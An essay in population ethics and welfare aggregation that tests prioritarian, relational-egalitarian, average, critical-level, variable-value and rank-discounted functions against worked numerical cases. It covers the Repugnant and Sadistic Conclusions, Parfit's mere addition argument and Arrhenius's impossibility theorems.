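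Weaker judgements also lead to extreme results. Suppose the prioritarian objects only to trading a loss of 0.9 for a gain of 1, at every level. If a unit is a year of very happy life, this means preferring 50 such years for each of two people to 49.1 for one and 51 for the other. It follows that a loss of 8 for one person outweighs any gain to the other. The results are still extreme if the prioritarian gives up the judgement at high levels. If they object to trading 0.75 for 1 at levels up to 100, then an outcome with everyone at 75 must be better than one with half at 55 and half at about 1.67 million.

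The square root avoids all this, but only because it rarely makes the small judgements. It ranks an equal pair above the pair that results when one person loses 0.9 and the other gains 1 only if both start at about 4.5 or lower. At 10 it ranks (9.1, 11) above (10, 10), and at higher levels it gets closer to the plain sum. Under the product, halving one person's welfare exactly cancels doubling another's, wherever they start.

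Functions that depend on gaps or ranks have a similar problem. We can also calculate Sen's total by listing people from best off to worst off, multiplying their numbers by 1, 3, 5 and so on, and dividing by n. For (2, 19), this is (1 × 19 + 3 × 2) / 2, or 12.5 again. Economists have generalised this by allowing any weights that don't fall as we move down the list. Nebel and Stefánsson consider 10,000 people and suppose that, for any two neighbours in the ranking, we would sometimes refuse to make the worse off person lose 0.9 so that the better off person gains 1. Each person's weight must then be less than 0.9 times the weight of the person just below. After thousands of such steps, the weights of the better off are almost zero. It is then better for everyone to be at the same level than for half to be 2 units lower and the other half 10^229 units higher.

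Sen's weights don't give this result, because neighbouring weights in a large population are nearly equal. The 10th and 11th best-off people have weights of 19 and 21, and 19 is more than 0.9 times 21, so Sen's measure allows the trade between them and between any two adjacent people lower down. The gap penalty with a = 1/4 behaves the same way. If the two worst-off people are equally well off, it rejects the trade between them in a population of up to six and allows it in a population of eight or more, even if the trade affects nobody else.

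Adding up the gaps instead of averaging them, as Temkin's work suggests, also leads to extreme aversion to inequality. Suppose that in a group of four, with two people 100 units better off than the other two, we would refuse to let one of the worse-off pair lose 0.99 units so that the other could gain 1. Nebel and Stefánsson show that we must then prefer leaving 2,000 people equally well off to an outcome in which half of them lose 1 unit and half gain a million. This happens because the number of gaps grows with the square of the population, while total welfare grows only in proportion to it.

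We can accept the extreme conclusions, but it is then hard to see why we shouldn't go all the way to leximin. We can give up the judgements about small stakes, which brings us closer to the plain sum. Or we can look for a better function, which Nebel and Stefánsson hope for but are pessimistic about finding. They think their results give some support to utilitarianism, at least for welfare.

Nebel and Stefánsson use percentages to answer the objection that we have no reliable intuitions about 0.9 units of welfare because the unit is arbitrary. Suppose that a prioritarian's ranking doesn't depend on the unit, and that at some level of welfare they refuse to make one person 0.5% worse off to make another 1% better off. They must then refuse to make one person 2% worse off to make the other better off by any amount. And if we can't trust our intuitions about such trades at all, we have no way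 to choose a degree of priority.

Total utilitarians have a version of the problem too. They usually say that inequality of wealth is bad because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Suppose that, for this reason alone, we would refuse to take $500 from one person to give $1,000 to another whenever they have equal wealth of up to $100,000. Then we must also think it better for both to have $75,000 than for one to have $67,000 and the other $17 trillion. Nebel and Stefánsson argue that counting the badness of inequality as a loss in people's welfare doesn't help if the loss follows one of the formulas above. A total utilitarian who reads Sen's formula as a measure of envy therefore faces the same choice as an egalitarian, between ignoring many small gaps and giving up enormous gains.

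## Functions that count relationships

Functions that respond only to inequality use just the list of welfare levels, so they give the same score whether Bob's welfare is 8 because he is grieving for Ann or because he has a toothache. Anyone who thinks Bob's connection to Ann matters in itself needs a function that also uses information about who is linked to whom.

Relational egalitarianism, which objects to inequality only between people who are connected in some significant way, comes close to the original objection about neighbours. Tarsney and colleagues give no formula for it, but a simple one starts with the total and subtracts a quarter of the welfare gap between each linked pair. If neighbours count as linked, the sad-neighbour case comes out like this:

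| Bob | Welfare | Total | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives elsewhere | (4, 10) | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Lives next door, unmoved | (4, 10) | 14 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Lives next door, grieving | (4, 8) | 12 | 1 | 11 |

If Bob grieves, living next door costs 3 instead of the 2 that the plain sum records.

### Is the extra loss the same grief again?

The formula subtracts the extra 1 because Ann is worse off than someone she is connected to. A total utilitarian will suspect that this 1 is Bob's grief counted a second time, but the formula still subtracts 1.5 for the link when Bob feels no grief. The penalty is smaller when he grieves, because his grief narrows the gap between them.

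The person who chose the formula may still have counted something twice if they set the penalty by imagining how it feels to be ill beside a healthy neighbour. We should therefore test the formula on a case where the gap bothers neither Ann nor Bob. Ann is at 4 and Bob at 10, with all effects included. Bob then moves to another city, which leaves both as well off as before. The score rises from 12.5 to 14, though it is hard to see what has improved.

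The formula looks more plausible when the link is more than a shared fence. Many people would object if an employer paid one of two workers far less for the same job, even if both were used to it. But they would want the employer to pay the workers equally, whereas under the formula the inequality would also stop counting against the outcome if one of them joined another firm and both welfare levels stayed the same.

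### What links do to the ranking

Bob's move raises the score without changing anyone's welfare, so the formula violates Pareto indifference. It also violates the Pareto principle. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 4, Bob has a welfare of 10, and they are strangers, so the score is 14. If they become friends and each gains 0.5, total welfare rises to 15, but the score falls to 13.5 because the gap of 6 between them now counts. Grill's sum of averages had the same fault.

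A lower penalty only makes the welfare differences in the examples smaller, and treating links as good doesn't help either. If every friendship adds 2 to the score, two people at 10 who become friends and each drop to 9.5 as a result score 21 instead of 20. Any value a link has beyond its effects on welfare, positive or negative, will outweigh a small enough change in everyone's welfare in the opposite direction.

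The formula also isn't separable, because whom we should help can depend on the welfare of someone who is linked to one of the candidates but unaffected by our choice. Suppose Ann and Carl are both at 4, and Dora is Ann's business partner but a stranger to Carl. We can give one unit of welfare to either Ann or Carl. If Dora is at 6, helping Ann also narrows a gap, so it adds 1.25 to the score, while helping Carl adds 1. If Dora is at 2, helping Ann widens a gap and adds only 0.75. A relational egalitarian can accept this because Ann and Dora are business partners.

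The problem is worse when people have many links. If Bob has five linked neighbours who are all worse off than he is, giving him another unit adds 1 to the total and 1.25 to the penalty, so the score falls even though no link has changed. Dividing each of Bob's penalties by his number of links would fix this, but then the gap between Ann and Bob would matter less whenever Bob made another friend.

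We can't sort people into communities, score each one separately and add up the scores, because someone can know two people who don't know each other. Suppose Ann, at 4, knows Bob, at 7, and Bob knows Carla, at 10, but Ann and Carla have never met. The formula counts two gaps of 3 and gives 19.5. If we treat all three as one community, we also count the gap of 6 between Ann and Carla, and the score is 18. If we put Ann and Bob in one community and Carla in another, we lose the link between Bob and Carla, and the score is 20.25. If we put Bob in both communities, we count his welfare twice. We can divide a population only where no link crosses the boundary, and chains of acquaintance probably leave very few such places.

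### Grief as part of a larger whole

The relational formula gives 11 whether Bob next door is grieving or has a toothache. But some people think his grief is *fitting*, meaning that it is the right response to a neighbour's suffering, and that (4, 8) with grief is better than (4, 10) with indifference. They can express this view using Moore's concept of organic unities, which are wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts.

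According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore held that two things worth a and b on their own are worth a + b + c together when they stand in the right relation. The c belongs to the whole, and the parts keep the values they had. He also held that hating something bad for its own sake is good, so being pained by another person's pain is good.

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore applied this to compassion, writing that "where an evil already exists, it is well that it should be pitied". He didn't use welfare numbers, but we can let c be the value of Bob's grief beyond its effect on anyone's welfare. The outcome with grief is then worth 12 + c and the outcome with indifference is worth 14, so the outcome with grief is better if c is more than 2. If c is 3, the outcome with grief is worth 15, while the outcome with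 an equally severe toothache instead is worth 12.

Moore didn't think that compassion could justify suffering. He held that when the suffering is real, the whole situation is never good, however admirable the response. An audience at *King Lear* can feel much the same compassion without anyone suffering. So in our case c must be less than 8. Otherwise, Ann's misfortune and Bob's grief would together be at least as good as both of them staying at 10.

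That limit is harder to keep to when more people grieve. Suppose Ann has seven neighbours, everyone starts at 10, and c is still 3 for each neighbour. The total before her misfortune is 80. Afterwards Ann is at 4, the neighbours have 56 between them, and their grief adds 21, for a total of 81. Her misfortune has made the world better, which is the paradox Moore wanted to avoid. To prevent this, the net gain from everybody's grief has to stay below 6 however many people grieve, so the value of one neighbour's grief has to shrink as more of them grieve. Someone who thinks each neighbour's grief is fitting for its own sake will find that hard to explain.

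### For whose sake?

If c is more than 2, this view conflicts with the Pareto principle, because it ranks (4, 8) above (4, 10) even though Bob is worse off in (4, 8) and Ann is no better off. Suppose Bob asks for the pill that would end his grief, and would never regret taking it. With c at 3, taking the pill lowers the value of the outcome from 15 to 14. A total utilitarian will object that Bob's continued grief benefits neither him nor Ann.

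Defenders can reply that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. *Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin 2003) argues against what it calls the Slogan, the claim that an outcome can't be worse in any way unless it is worse for somebody. Suppose that vicious sinners do better than saints in one outcome, and that in a second the saints are just as well off but the sinners get what they deserve. Temkin says most people think the first outcome is worse in at least one respect, although it isn't worse for anybody. He accepts for the sake of argument that only sentient beings are proper objects of moral concern, but holds that they are also the source of values, including friendship, love and altruism, that go beyond how well people's lives go.

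In the case of the saints, as in Bob's, somebody does worse and nobody does better. Total utilitarians can deny that anyone deserves to suffer, but critics who accept that some people do are in a weaker position. Roger Crisp, Temkin's opponent in the article, made an exception for desert in his own principle, and Temkin asks why it should be the only exception.

Still, Temkin claims only that outcomes can be better or worse in some respect without being so for anyone, and he insists that equality and welfare both matter. That would support a positive c, but not one large enough to outweigh Bob's loss of 2, which is what defenders of grief need. Suppose c is 1. Grief then scores 13, which is better than a toothache and worse than indifference. This ranking is easier to believe, but a c of 1 still conflicts with the Pareto principle in other cases. If the toothache only brought Bob down to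 8.5, it would score 12.5, so grief would rank higher even though he would be better off with the toothache.

### Moving the pattern into the inputs

We can also attach the extra value c to one of the parts, so that the part is worth a + c in this setting, instead of adding c to the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this the variability version of Moore's principle. The total is the same either way, but Moore couldn't accept this version because he held that a thing's intrinsic value can't depend on what surrounds it.

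Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, gives defenders of sums a further reply. Adding the value of a pleasure to the disvalue of someone's suffering seems to make the suffering less bad whenever somebody enjoys it. Defenders can answer that being pleased has no value apart from what the pleasure is about. Only the full state, such as being pleased that Ann is ill, has a value, and that value may be negative. In the same way, Bob's grief for Ann would get a single value, with no extra value for the whole. But this helps total utilitarians only if it is a value *for Bob*, because they add up only how well people's lives go.

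Broome (1991) makes this kind of move for unfairness in *Weighing Goods*. He counts unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it, so it lowers her welfare. He takes fairness to concern people's claims to a good. According to *Treating Broome Fairly*, his principle for the simplest cases is to treat equal claims equally, so whether one person has been treated fairly depends on how others have been treated. This makes Ann's own welfare depend on a comparison with Bob.

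Broome doesn't use the relational formula, but it shows how the move works. Suppose that being worse off than a neighbour is unfair, and that this unfairness lowers the worse-off person's wellbeing by a quarter of the gap.

| Bob | Ann's welfare, with unfairness | Bob's welfare | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives elsewhere | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Lives next door, unmoved | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Lives next door, grieving | 3 | 8 | 11 |

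The sums equal the earlier scores, but the function is now a plain sum. The conflict with the Pareto principle also disappears. When the two strangers became friends, each seemed to gain 0.5. If we count the unfairness, Ann falls from 4 to 3, so the friendship is bad for her and the Pareto principle no longer implies that the score should rise.

In the last two rows, Bob's grief raises Ann's figure from 2.5 to 3, which is odd because she feels no better. Temkin notes that the Levelling Down Objection fails on Broome's view, because a loss to the better-off person can be good for someone. But anyone who finds it absurd that Bob's grief improves things in one way may find it at least as absurd that it improves Ann's life.

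### Is addition now true by definition?

Critics can complain that this makes the sum impossible to refute, because whenever a pattern seems to matter, we can deduct from someone's number until the total comes out right. As with Sen's formula, it doesn't matter whose number we change. We could deduct the 1.5 from Bob for enjoying an unfair advantage, and the sum would still be 12.5.

The complaint is correct about the arithmetic, since a sum can match any function if the numbers can be anything we like. Broome's approach may seem to invite the complaint, because he doesn't say what goes into the numbers. Cullity (2005), reviewing Broome's *Weighing Lives*, explains that Broome's two books aim to say how people's well-being should be combined, not what it consists of.

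But the numbers can't be anything we like if they have to measure how good each life is for the person who lives it. If we deduct 1.5 from Ann, we must accept that she would be better off at 3 among equals than at 4 beside Bob, even if she never noticed the difference. A friend who cared only about Ann would then have a reason to choose the 3 for her. We can reject this claim about Ann's life.

Temkin gives a good example for testing such claims. Some people stumble on rare berries that make them immortal, and everyone else still dies. A child complains that it isn't fair that she has to die when Katie doesn't, and Temkin thinks she is right, even if the berries make nothing worse for her. But if the unfairness harms the child, then her mother has some reason, purely for the child's sake, to wish that Katie would die too, which is very hard to believe. It is easier to believe that a doctor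 harms Carl by giving Ann the only dose without a draw, because the doctor has ignored Carl's claim. Broome's principle is about how people treat claims, so it doesn't apply to the berries, which nobody distributed.

So the move works only for some patterns. Someone who thinks the berries make the world less fair without harming the child is counting a value that the sum leaves out. The survival of the Awá's culture in the rescue case may be another.

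It is unclear whether the value of fitting grief is part of anyone's welfare. It might belong to Bob, because responding well to a friend's suffering is part of a good life. If c is 3, his welfare is then 11 rather than 8, and the pill would harm him. It might instead belong to Ann, because it is good for her to have someone who grieves for her, and then she could excuse Bob from grieving. In both cases, total value is still the sum of individual welfare. But if the value belongs to neither of them, the sum leaves it out. Temkin thinks Broome stretches the concept of well-being too far, and for the berries at least he seems to be right.

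### Comparing outcomes instead of people

Relational functions compare people within an outcome, but they still give each outcome its own score. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) asks whether outcomes always have such scores. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on what is in it. On the Essentially Comparative View, which factors matter, and how much, can depend on the alternative, so an outcome may have different values when compared with different alternatives.

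One of his examples is the narrow person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people. In a simple version, we compare two outcomes by looking only at the people who exist in both.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | never exists |
| Q | never exists | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | never exists | 3 |

Only Bob exists in both P and Q, and he is better off in Q. Only Carl exists in both Q and R, and he is better off in R. Only Ann exists in both R and P, and she is better off in P. So Q is better than P, R is better than Q, and P is better than R. No function can reproduce this ranking, because P would have to score higher than itself. The plain sum is 4 for all three.

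Circular rankings violate *transitivity*, the principle that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Temkin argues that ordinary judgements about pain violate it too. Nearly everyone he asks prefers a pain to a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. Repeated often enough, this choice leads from two years of torture to one extra mosquito bite a month for a very long life, so transitivity implies that the torture is better than the bites. He estimates that more than 95% of the thousands of people he has asked reject that conclusion.

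Total utilitarians can keep transitivity by accepting that enough mosquito bites are worse than torture. Temkin used to conclude that transitivity is false. He now thinks only that we must give up at least one of several very plausible beliefs, and he can't decide which. *Essentially Comparative Concepts* argues that Temkin's notion of essential comparativity conflates two ideas, and that his arguments for treating equality and utility as essentially comparative are often unconvincing.

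Even if outcomes lack fixed values, we could avoid the circle by scoring each outcome relative to all the available options. When P, Q and R are all possible, they differ only in who occupies which place, so we can call them equally good. But if R becomes impossible, Q is better than P, because only Bob exists in both. Whether Q is better than P therefore depends on whether R is available, even if nobody chooses R.

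## Functions that respond to population size

Choices that affect who exists often also affect how many people exist, and in these cases the sum leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. People's effects on one another may seem to offer a way to avoid it. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 10, and an eleventh is born whose welfare will be 1. If the extra crowding lowers the welfare of each of the ten by 0.2, the total falls from 100 to 99. A total utilitarian therefore thinks it would have been better if the eleventh person hadn't been born, even though their life is worth living.

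Because of crowding, adding people can lower total welfare long before lives become barely worth living. In a village of n people where everyone's welfare is 11 - 0.1n, for example, ten people would each be at 10. The total peaks at 302.5, with 55 people at 5.5 each. With 109 people, everyone would be at 0.1 and the total would be only 10.9.

Some people infer that total utilitarianism doesn't imply the Repugnant Conclusion unless we assume a special relation between population and welfare. Suppose there is enough food for 100 people, everyone gets an equal share, and a life has welfare 1 with three meals a day and 0 with less. Total welfare rises to 100, falls to 0 when the 101st person arrives, and stays there as more people arrive.

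The arithmetic is right, but the Repugnant Conclusion compares populations whose final welfare levels are given, with the effects of crowding included. It doesn't predict what happens when we keep adding people to a village. Ten villages of 109 people each, all at welfare 0.1, have a total of 109, which is more than the 100 of a single village of ten people at 10. A total utilitarian would much prefer ten villages of 55 people, but still has to rank the ten crowded villages above the one happy village. Crowding affects which populations are possible, but not how the sum ranks them.

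The resources each life requires affect whether the Repugnant Conclusion is a practical worry. If keeping someone at a welfare level of 0.1 takes nearly as much land and food as keeping them at 5, a huge population of barely good lives is never the best use of the land. The worry is more serious for simpler creatures. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) gives the example of oysters whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. If an oyster could live at 0.1 on a thousandth of what keeps one person at 10, the same resources would produce a total of 100 in oysters and 10 in people.

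### Four functions

Anyone who still thinks that ten people at 10 are better than 2,000 at 0.1 needs a different function. Philosophers and economists have mainly discussed four such functions. As before, Tot is total welfare and n is the number of people, but w1, w2 and so on are now ordered from the worst-off person up.

| Function | Value of an outcome | Additive? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Tot / n | No |
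| Critical-level | Tot - c × n, here with c = 1 | Yes |
| Variable-value | 100 × Tot / (100 + n) | No |
| Rank-discounted | 0.8 × w1 + 0.8² × w2 + 0.8³ × w3 + ... | No |

Variable-value functions are a compromise between the total and the average. Thomas Hurka introduced them in 1983, and Ng later gave one a precise form. The version in the table equals the average multiplied by 100n / (100 + n), where n is the number of people. When n is small, the multiplier is close to n, so the function behaves like the total. When n is large, the multiplier is close to its limit of 100, so adding people hardly changes it and the function behaves like the average.

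The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed the rank-discounted function. *Utilitarianism on the front lines* (2022) compares the function's shrinking weights to how economists discount the future, with a person's rank in place of the date. It also describes a general version with a critical level.

| Function | 10 people at 10 | 2,000 people at 0.1 | 10 at 10, plus one at -1 | 10 at 10, plus two at 1 |
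|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 200 | 99 | 102 |
| Average | 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Critical-level | 90 | -1,800 | 88 | 90 |
| Variable-value | 90.9 | 9.5 | 89.2 | 91.1 |
| Rank-discounted | 35.7 | 0.4 | 27.8 | 24.3 |

All four rank the ten happy people above the 2,000. The critical-level function counts each life at 0.1 as a loss. Under the other three, however many such lives there are, the average stays at 0.1, the variable-value score can't reach 10, and the rank-discounted score can't exceed 0.4. In *Rank-additive Population Axiology*, Pivato traces this strategy of limiting the score to a remark by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen compared the Repugnant Conclusion to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble offers ever larger prizes with ever smaller probabilities and so has an infinite expected value. In both cases one factor shrinks almost to nothing while another grows without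 limit, and Cowen suggested capping the value that either can contribute.

The functions differ in how good a new life must be to raise the score if it affects nobody else. It must be above 0 under the sum and above 1 under the critical-level function. When ten people are at 10, it must be above 10 under the average and above about 8.9 under the rank-discounted function. Under the variable-value function, it must be above 0.9 when ten people are at 10, and above 9.1 when a thousand people are.

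These requirements don't depend on crowding. If the newcomer at 1 affects nobody else, the average still falls from 10 to about 9.2. If the newcomer also lowers the welfare of each of the ten by 0.2, the average falls to 9, so most of the fall comes from averaging itself. If more people means less for each, the welfare figures already include that loss, so people who favor the average for this reason count the newcomer against the outcome twice.

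### Bad lives instead of good ones

In the addition case, adding one person at -1 is better than adding two people at 1 under both the average and the rank-discounted function. This is an instance of what Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls the *Sadistic Conclusion*, which says that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare, even if neither addition affects anyone else.

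The variable-value function avoids the Sadistic Conclusion in our small case, but not in larger ones. With 43 people at 10, adding two people at 1 is better than adding one at -1, but with 44 or more the ranking reverses. At 1,000 people, adding the two good lives gives a score of 907.6 and adding the bad one gives 908.2. Ng's own function multiplies the average by 1 + k + k² + …, with one term per person. Arrhenius tests it with k = 0.9 and a single person at 100. Adding two people at 1 gives about 92, and adding one at -1 gives about 94. Ng accepted that adding good lives can lower his score, but argued that choosing k close to 1 would limit this to less compelling cases. Moving the factor closer to 1 also helps rank-discounting. With a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.8, it ranks the addition case as the sum does until there are 36 people at 10.

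With c = 1, the critical-level function also gives the sum's ranking in the addition case, and it goes wrong there only if c is above 3. But any positive critical level leads to the Sadistic Conclusion in some cases. With c = 1, adding three people at 0.2 lowers the score by 2.4, while adding one person at -1 lowers it by 2. Arrhenius points out that critical-level views also imply the *Strong Sadistic Conclusion*, which is worse. It says that however terrible a population's lives are, some population whose lives are all worth living is worse. For example, a million people in agony at -100 score -101 million, and 113 million people at 0.1 score about -102 million. I find this harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion, where the population ranked higher at least has lives that are good for the people who live them.

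The average avoids the strong version, because a population of good lives always has a higher average than a population of bad ones. But if a thousand people are at -10, adding someone at -9 raises the average, so creating a person who will suffer almost as much as the rest counts as an improvement. It also counts as an improvement under the variable-value function, but not under the critical-level and rank-discounted functions, where adding a bad life always lowers the score. The average also ranks one person at 10.1 above a billion people at 10, while the other three functions do not.

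Rank-discounting has its own problem with fixed populations. With a factor of 0.8, each person has 0.8 times the weight of the person just below, so in a population of a hundred, the ten worst-off together have almost 90% of the weight. This drop from one person to the next is steep enough for the extreme aversion to inequality that Nebel and Stefánsson describe. A factor near 1 makes the drop gentler, but in a large enough population the best-off still count for almost nothing.

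### The mere addition argument

Parfit's *mere addition* argument shows that we can't avoid all this just by rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion and leaving everything else as it was. We can apply the argument to the large-population case by adding a stage in the middle.

1. Start with A, which is ten people at 10. Add 1,990 people at 0.05 in a distant place, where they affect nobody, and call the result A+. Every new life is worth living and nobody has lost anything, so A+ is at least as good as A.
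2. Compare A+ with Z, in which all 2,000 people are at 0.1. Total welfare is higher in Z, at 200 against 199.5, so the average is higher too, and there is no inequality. So Z is better than A+.
3. Since Z is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, Z is better than A.

| Function | A | A+ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 199.5 | 200 |
| Average | 10 | 0.09975 | 0.1 |
| Critical-level | 90 | -1,800.5 | -1,800 |
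| Variable-value | 90.9 | 9.50 | 9.52 |
| Rank-discounted | 35.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sider's | 44.63 | 44.66 | 0.5 |

The average, critical-level, variable-value and rank-discounted functions all rank Z above A+ and A+ below A. They imply that the ten happy people's world became worse when people with mildly good lives came to exist somewhere else. This is closely tied to the Sadistic Conclusion, because if adding enough slightly good lives lowers the score a lot, adding one slightly bad life will often lower it less. *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion* (Franz and Spears 2020) gives weak conditions under which a function satisfies the mere addition principle exactly when it avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. People who reject mere addition therefore shouldn't treat the Sadistic Conclusion as a separate and surprising problem. They have already accepted that adding good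 lives can make things worse, and the remaining question is how much worse.

The last row shows a function that the philosopher Theodore Sider described in 1991. Its weights shrink like those of the rank-discounted function, but they start from the happiest person, who gets full weight, while the next gets 0.8, and so on. People with negative welfare form a separate list, with full weight for the worst life. Sider's function accepts mere addition, and in the addition case it ranks the two good lives first. But it rejects the step from A+ to Z, because raising 1,990 people who have almost no weight can't make up for what the ten lose. It ranks the unequal pair first by 20.6 to 18, and even puts (11, 8.8) above (10, 10), although the total is lower. Arrhenius adds a case in which countless people already live in hell. Adding one more hellish life and one life barely worth living counts as an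 improvement, because the hellish life has almost no weight and the other has full weight. Sider didn't recommend the function, because of its results for distributive justice.

Some critics reject mere addition because A+ is unequal. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, uses a version that is harder to reject. Suppose the welfare of the ten original people also rises from 10 to 11 when the 1,990 others are added. Everyone who existed before is then better off, and every new life is worth living. The average, critical-level, variable-value and rank-discounted functions still rank the result far below A.

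The other way to stop the argument is to deny step 3, as Temkin's doubts about transitivity would allow. We could then say that Z is better than A+, A+ is better than A, and A is better than Z. Arrhenius objects that each outcome is then worse than one of the others, so if an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, someone who must choose among the three acts wrongly whatever they do. One could accept that as a tragic dilemma, but Arrhenius thinks it must be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly. One could also say that the three acts are neither right nor wrong, but then morality gives no guidance on the choice. Arrhenius also shows that the paradox returns when we state it in terms of what people ought to do. Cato, in *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations*, finds that fairly weak consistency conditions on choices are enough to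 produce the paradox, though he also presents a choice function that avoids it.

### Impossibility theorems

Arrhenius proved in 2000 that the failures of these functions aren't bad luck. His theorem uses three conditions that seem hard to deny:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone else, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are even worse off.
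- For some number of people, adding that many very happy people and one person slightly below zero is at least as good as adding the same number of people barely above zero.

Any ranking by welfare that meets these conditions implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or a strongly anti-egalitarian conclusion. Sider's function has a conclusion of the last kind, since it can rank one population above another that has less inequality and a higher total.

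In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (January 2025), Norihito Sakamoto proves a related theorem in a few lines, which we can follow with our own numbers. If we reject the Sadistic Conclusion, adding one person at a tiny positive level is at least as good as adding 1,990 people at a tiny negative level, and adding 1,990 people just above zero is at least as good as adding one just below. As these levels shrink towards zero, continuity implies that adding one person at 0 is just as good as adding 1,990 people at 0.

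Now suppose that improving other people's lives enough can make up for adding one person at 0. Say that ten people at 12 and one at 0 are at least as good as ten people at 10. Then ten people at 12 and 1,990 at 0 are also at least as good. Sharing their 120 units equally would put all 2,000 at 0.06, which is no worse if equality is no worse than inequality. Everyone at 0.1 is better than that, so Z is better than A. If the ten had to rise to 12,000 to make up for the person at 0, the same argument would work with more people at 0.

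Sakamoto avoids the problem by denying that other people's gains can always make up for one person having a welfare of 0. One function that does this adds two terms. The first is the arctangent of total welfare, which rises with the total but stays below 1.58. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which is the nth root of the product of all n people's welfare levels and counts as 0 if anybody is at or below zero.

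The function scores the ten happy people at about 11.6 and the 2,000 others at 1.7. In the addition case, it gives 8.4 for the two good lives and 1.6 for the bad one. Most people want both rankings. But if a trillion people live at 1,000 and one person lives at exactly 0, the score is below 1.58, which is lower than the 1.79 for a single person at 1. Sakamoto uses a similar example, a galactic utopia that one neutral life ruins, to argue that his own solution is unacceptable. He also constructs a discontinuous function that compares the unhappy lives first, and the happy ones only if the unhappy ones are tied. Under that function, a single person slightly below zero outweighs any gain to the happy.

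A separable function with a critical level also implies something like the Repugnant Conclusion for people just above that level. With c = 1, ten people at 10 score 90, and 901 people at 1.1 score 90.1. Raising the critical level until lives just above it no longer seem drab creates another problem, since with c = 8, one person at 8 is better than a million people at 7.9. Cato and Harada (2023) reach a similar result by another route in *A simple impossibility theorem in population ethics*, proving that any rule that has two reasonable properties and avoids the Sadistic Conclusion must imply a weak version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

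Arrhenius weakened the theorems' conditions in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) and found that they were still inconsistent. This counts against defending the critical-level function on the ground that the original conditions were too strong. He replaced the Repugnant Conclusion with the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, in which the supposedly better population contains many terrible lives and a vast number barely worth living. He also replaced mere addition with the much weaker claim that, roughly, adding some number of horrible lives is worse than adding good ones.

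Adding up welfare gives the wrong ranking here. Fifty people at -100 and 60,000 at 0.1 have a total welfare of 1,000, so total utilitarians must rank them above the ten happy people. The critical-level function avoids this result, but it can't imply that enough horrible lives outweigh any number of good ones.

### Goods that mild pleasures can't outweigh

Thomas (2018), in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, argues that some of the theorems use a supposedly egalitarian condition that doesn't capture what egalitarians believe, and that the others take the structure of welfare for granted. If every life's welfare is a single real number, enough lives at 0.1 must add up to more than any fixed total. Parfit's image of a heap of nearly empty milk bottles relies on the same assumption.

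Nebel keeps the sum but represents the welfare in each life by a pair of numbers instead of one. Suppose the first number measures an important part of welfare, which might include friendship and knowledge, and the second measures a trivial part made up of mild pleasures. The first number determines the ranking, and the second only breaks ties. If the ten happy people are each at (10, 0) and the 2,000 others are each at (0, 0.1), the sums are (100, 0) and (0, 200). The ten happy people have the better total, and no number of extra people at (0, 0.1) would change that. The same idea explains why a million years of an excellent life might be better for someone than an oyster's life of any length.

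The idea is attractive because it locates the problem in how we measure welfare, so the function can stay the same. But the simple version is extreme. Suppose we can give a million people at (0, 0.1) a large amount of extra pleasure, with a one in a billion risk that one of the happy people loses everything important in their life. The expected loss in the important part is tiny, but it still outweighs any gain in the trivial part. Nebel rejects the simple ordering and looks for a less extreme one.

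Arrhenius's best-known impossibility theorems assume that we can get from an excellent life to a barely good one in a finite number of small steps. Lexical views escape these theorems by denying that assumption. But all our actions that affect populations have more than one possible outcome, as Thornley points out in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*. He proves versions of the theorems for risky prospects that don't need the small steps, so lexical views don't escape them.

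A less extreme lexical view, on which enough excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones but a single excellent life isn't, is hard to combine with separability. Suppose that ten excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, but that a million drab lives are at least as good as one excellent life. If we can ignore everyone else, swapping one excellent life for a million drab ones never makes things worse. Ten such swaps replace ten excellent lives with ten million drab ones without making things worse, which contradicts the first claim. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, shows that a weaker form of the assumption about ignoring others is enough for a similar collapse. Someone who wants the less extreme view therefore has to give up a good deal of separability, or deny that we can always compare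 one excellent life with a million drab ones.

### Leaving some populations unranked

Parfit suggested something like that denial. In the mere addition argument, he thought A+ might be not worse than A without being at least as good as A. If so, Z can be better than A+ without being better than A. Nebel (2015) examines a function of this kind, *critical-band utilitarianism*, in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*. It uses a range of critical levels, and one outcome is at least as good as another only if its score is at least as high for every level in the range.

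Let the range run from 0 to 5. In the large-population case, the 2,000 people score higher when c = 0 and the ten score higher when c = 1, so neither population is better, and they aren't equally good either. The addition case is also unranked, because adding the two good lives scores higher when c = 0, by 102 to 99, and adding the bad life scores higher when c = 5, by 44 to 42. The function therefore doesn't rank Z above A or adding the bad life above adding the good ones, but it doesn't rank them the other way round either.

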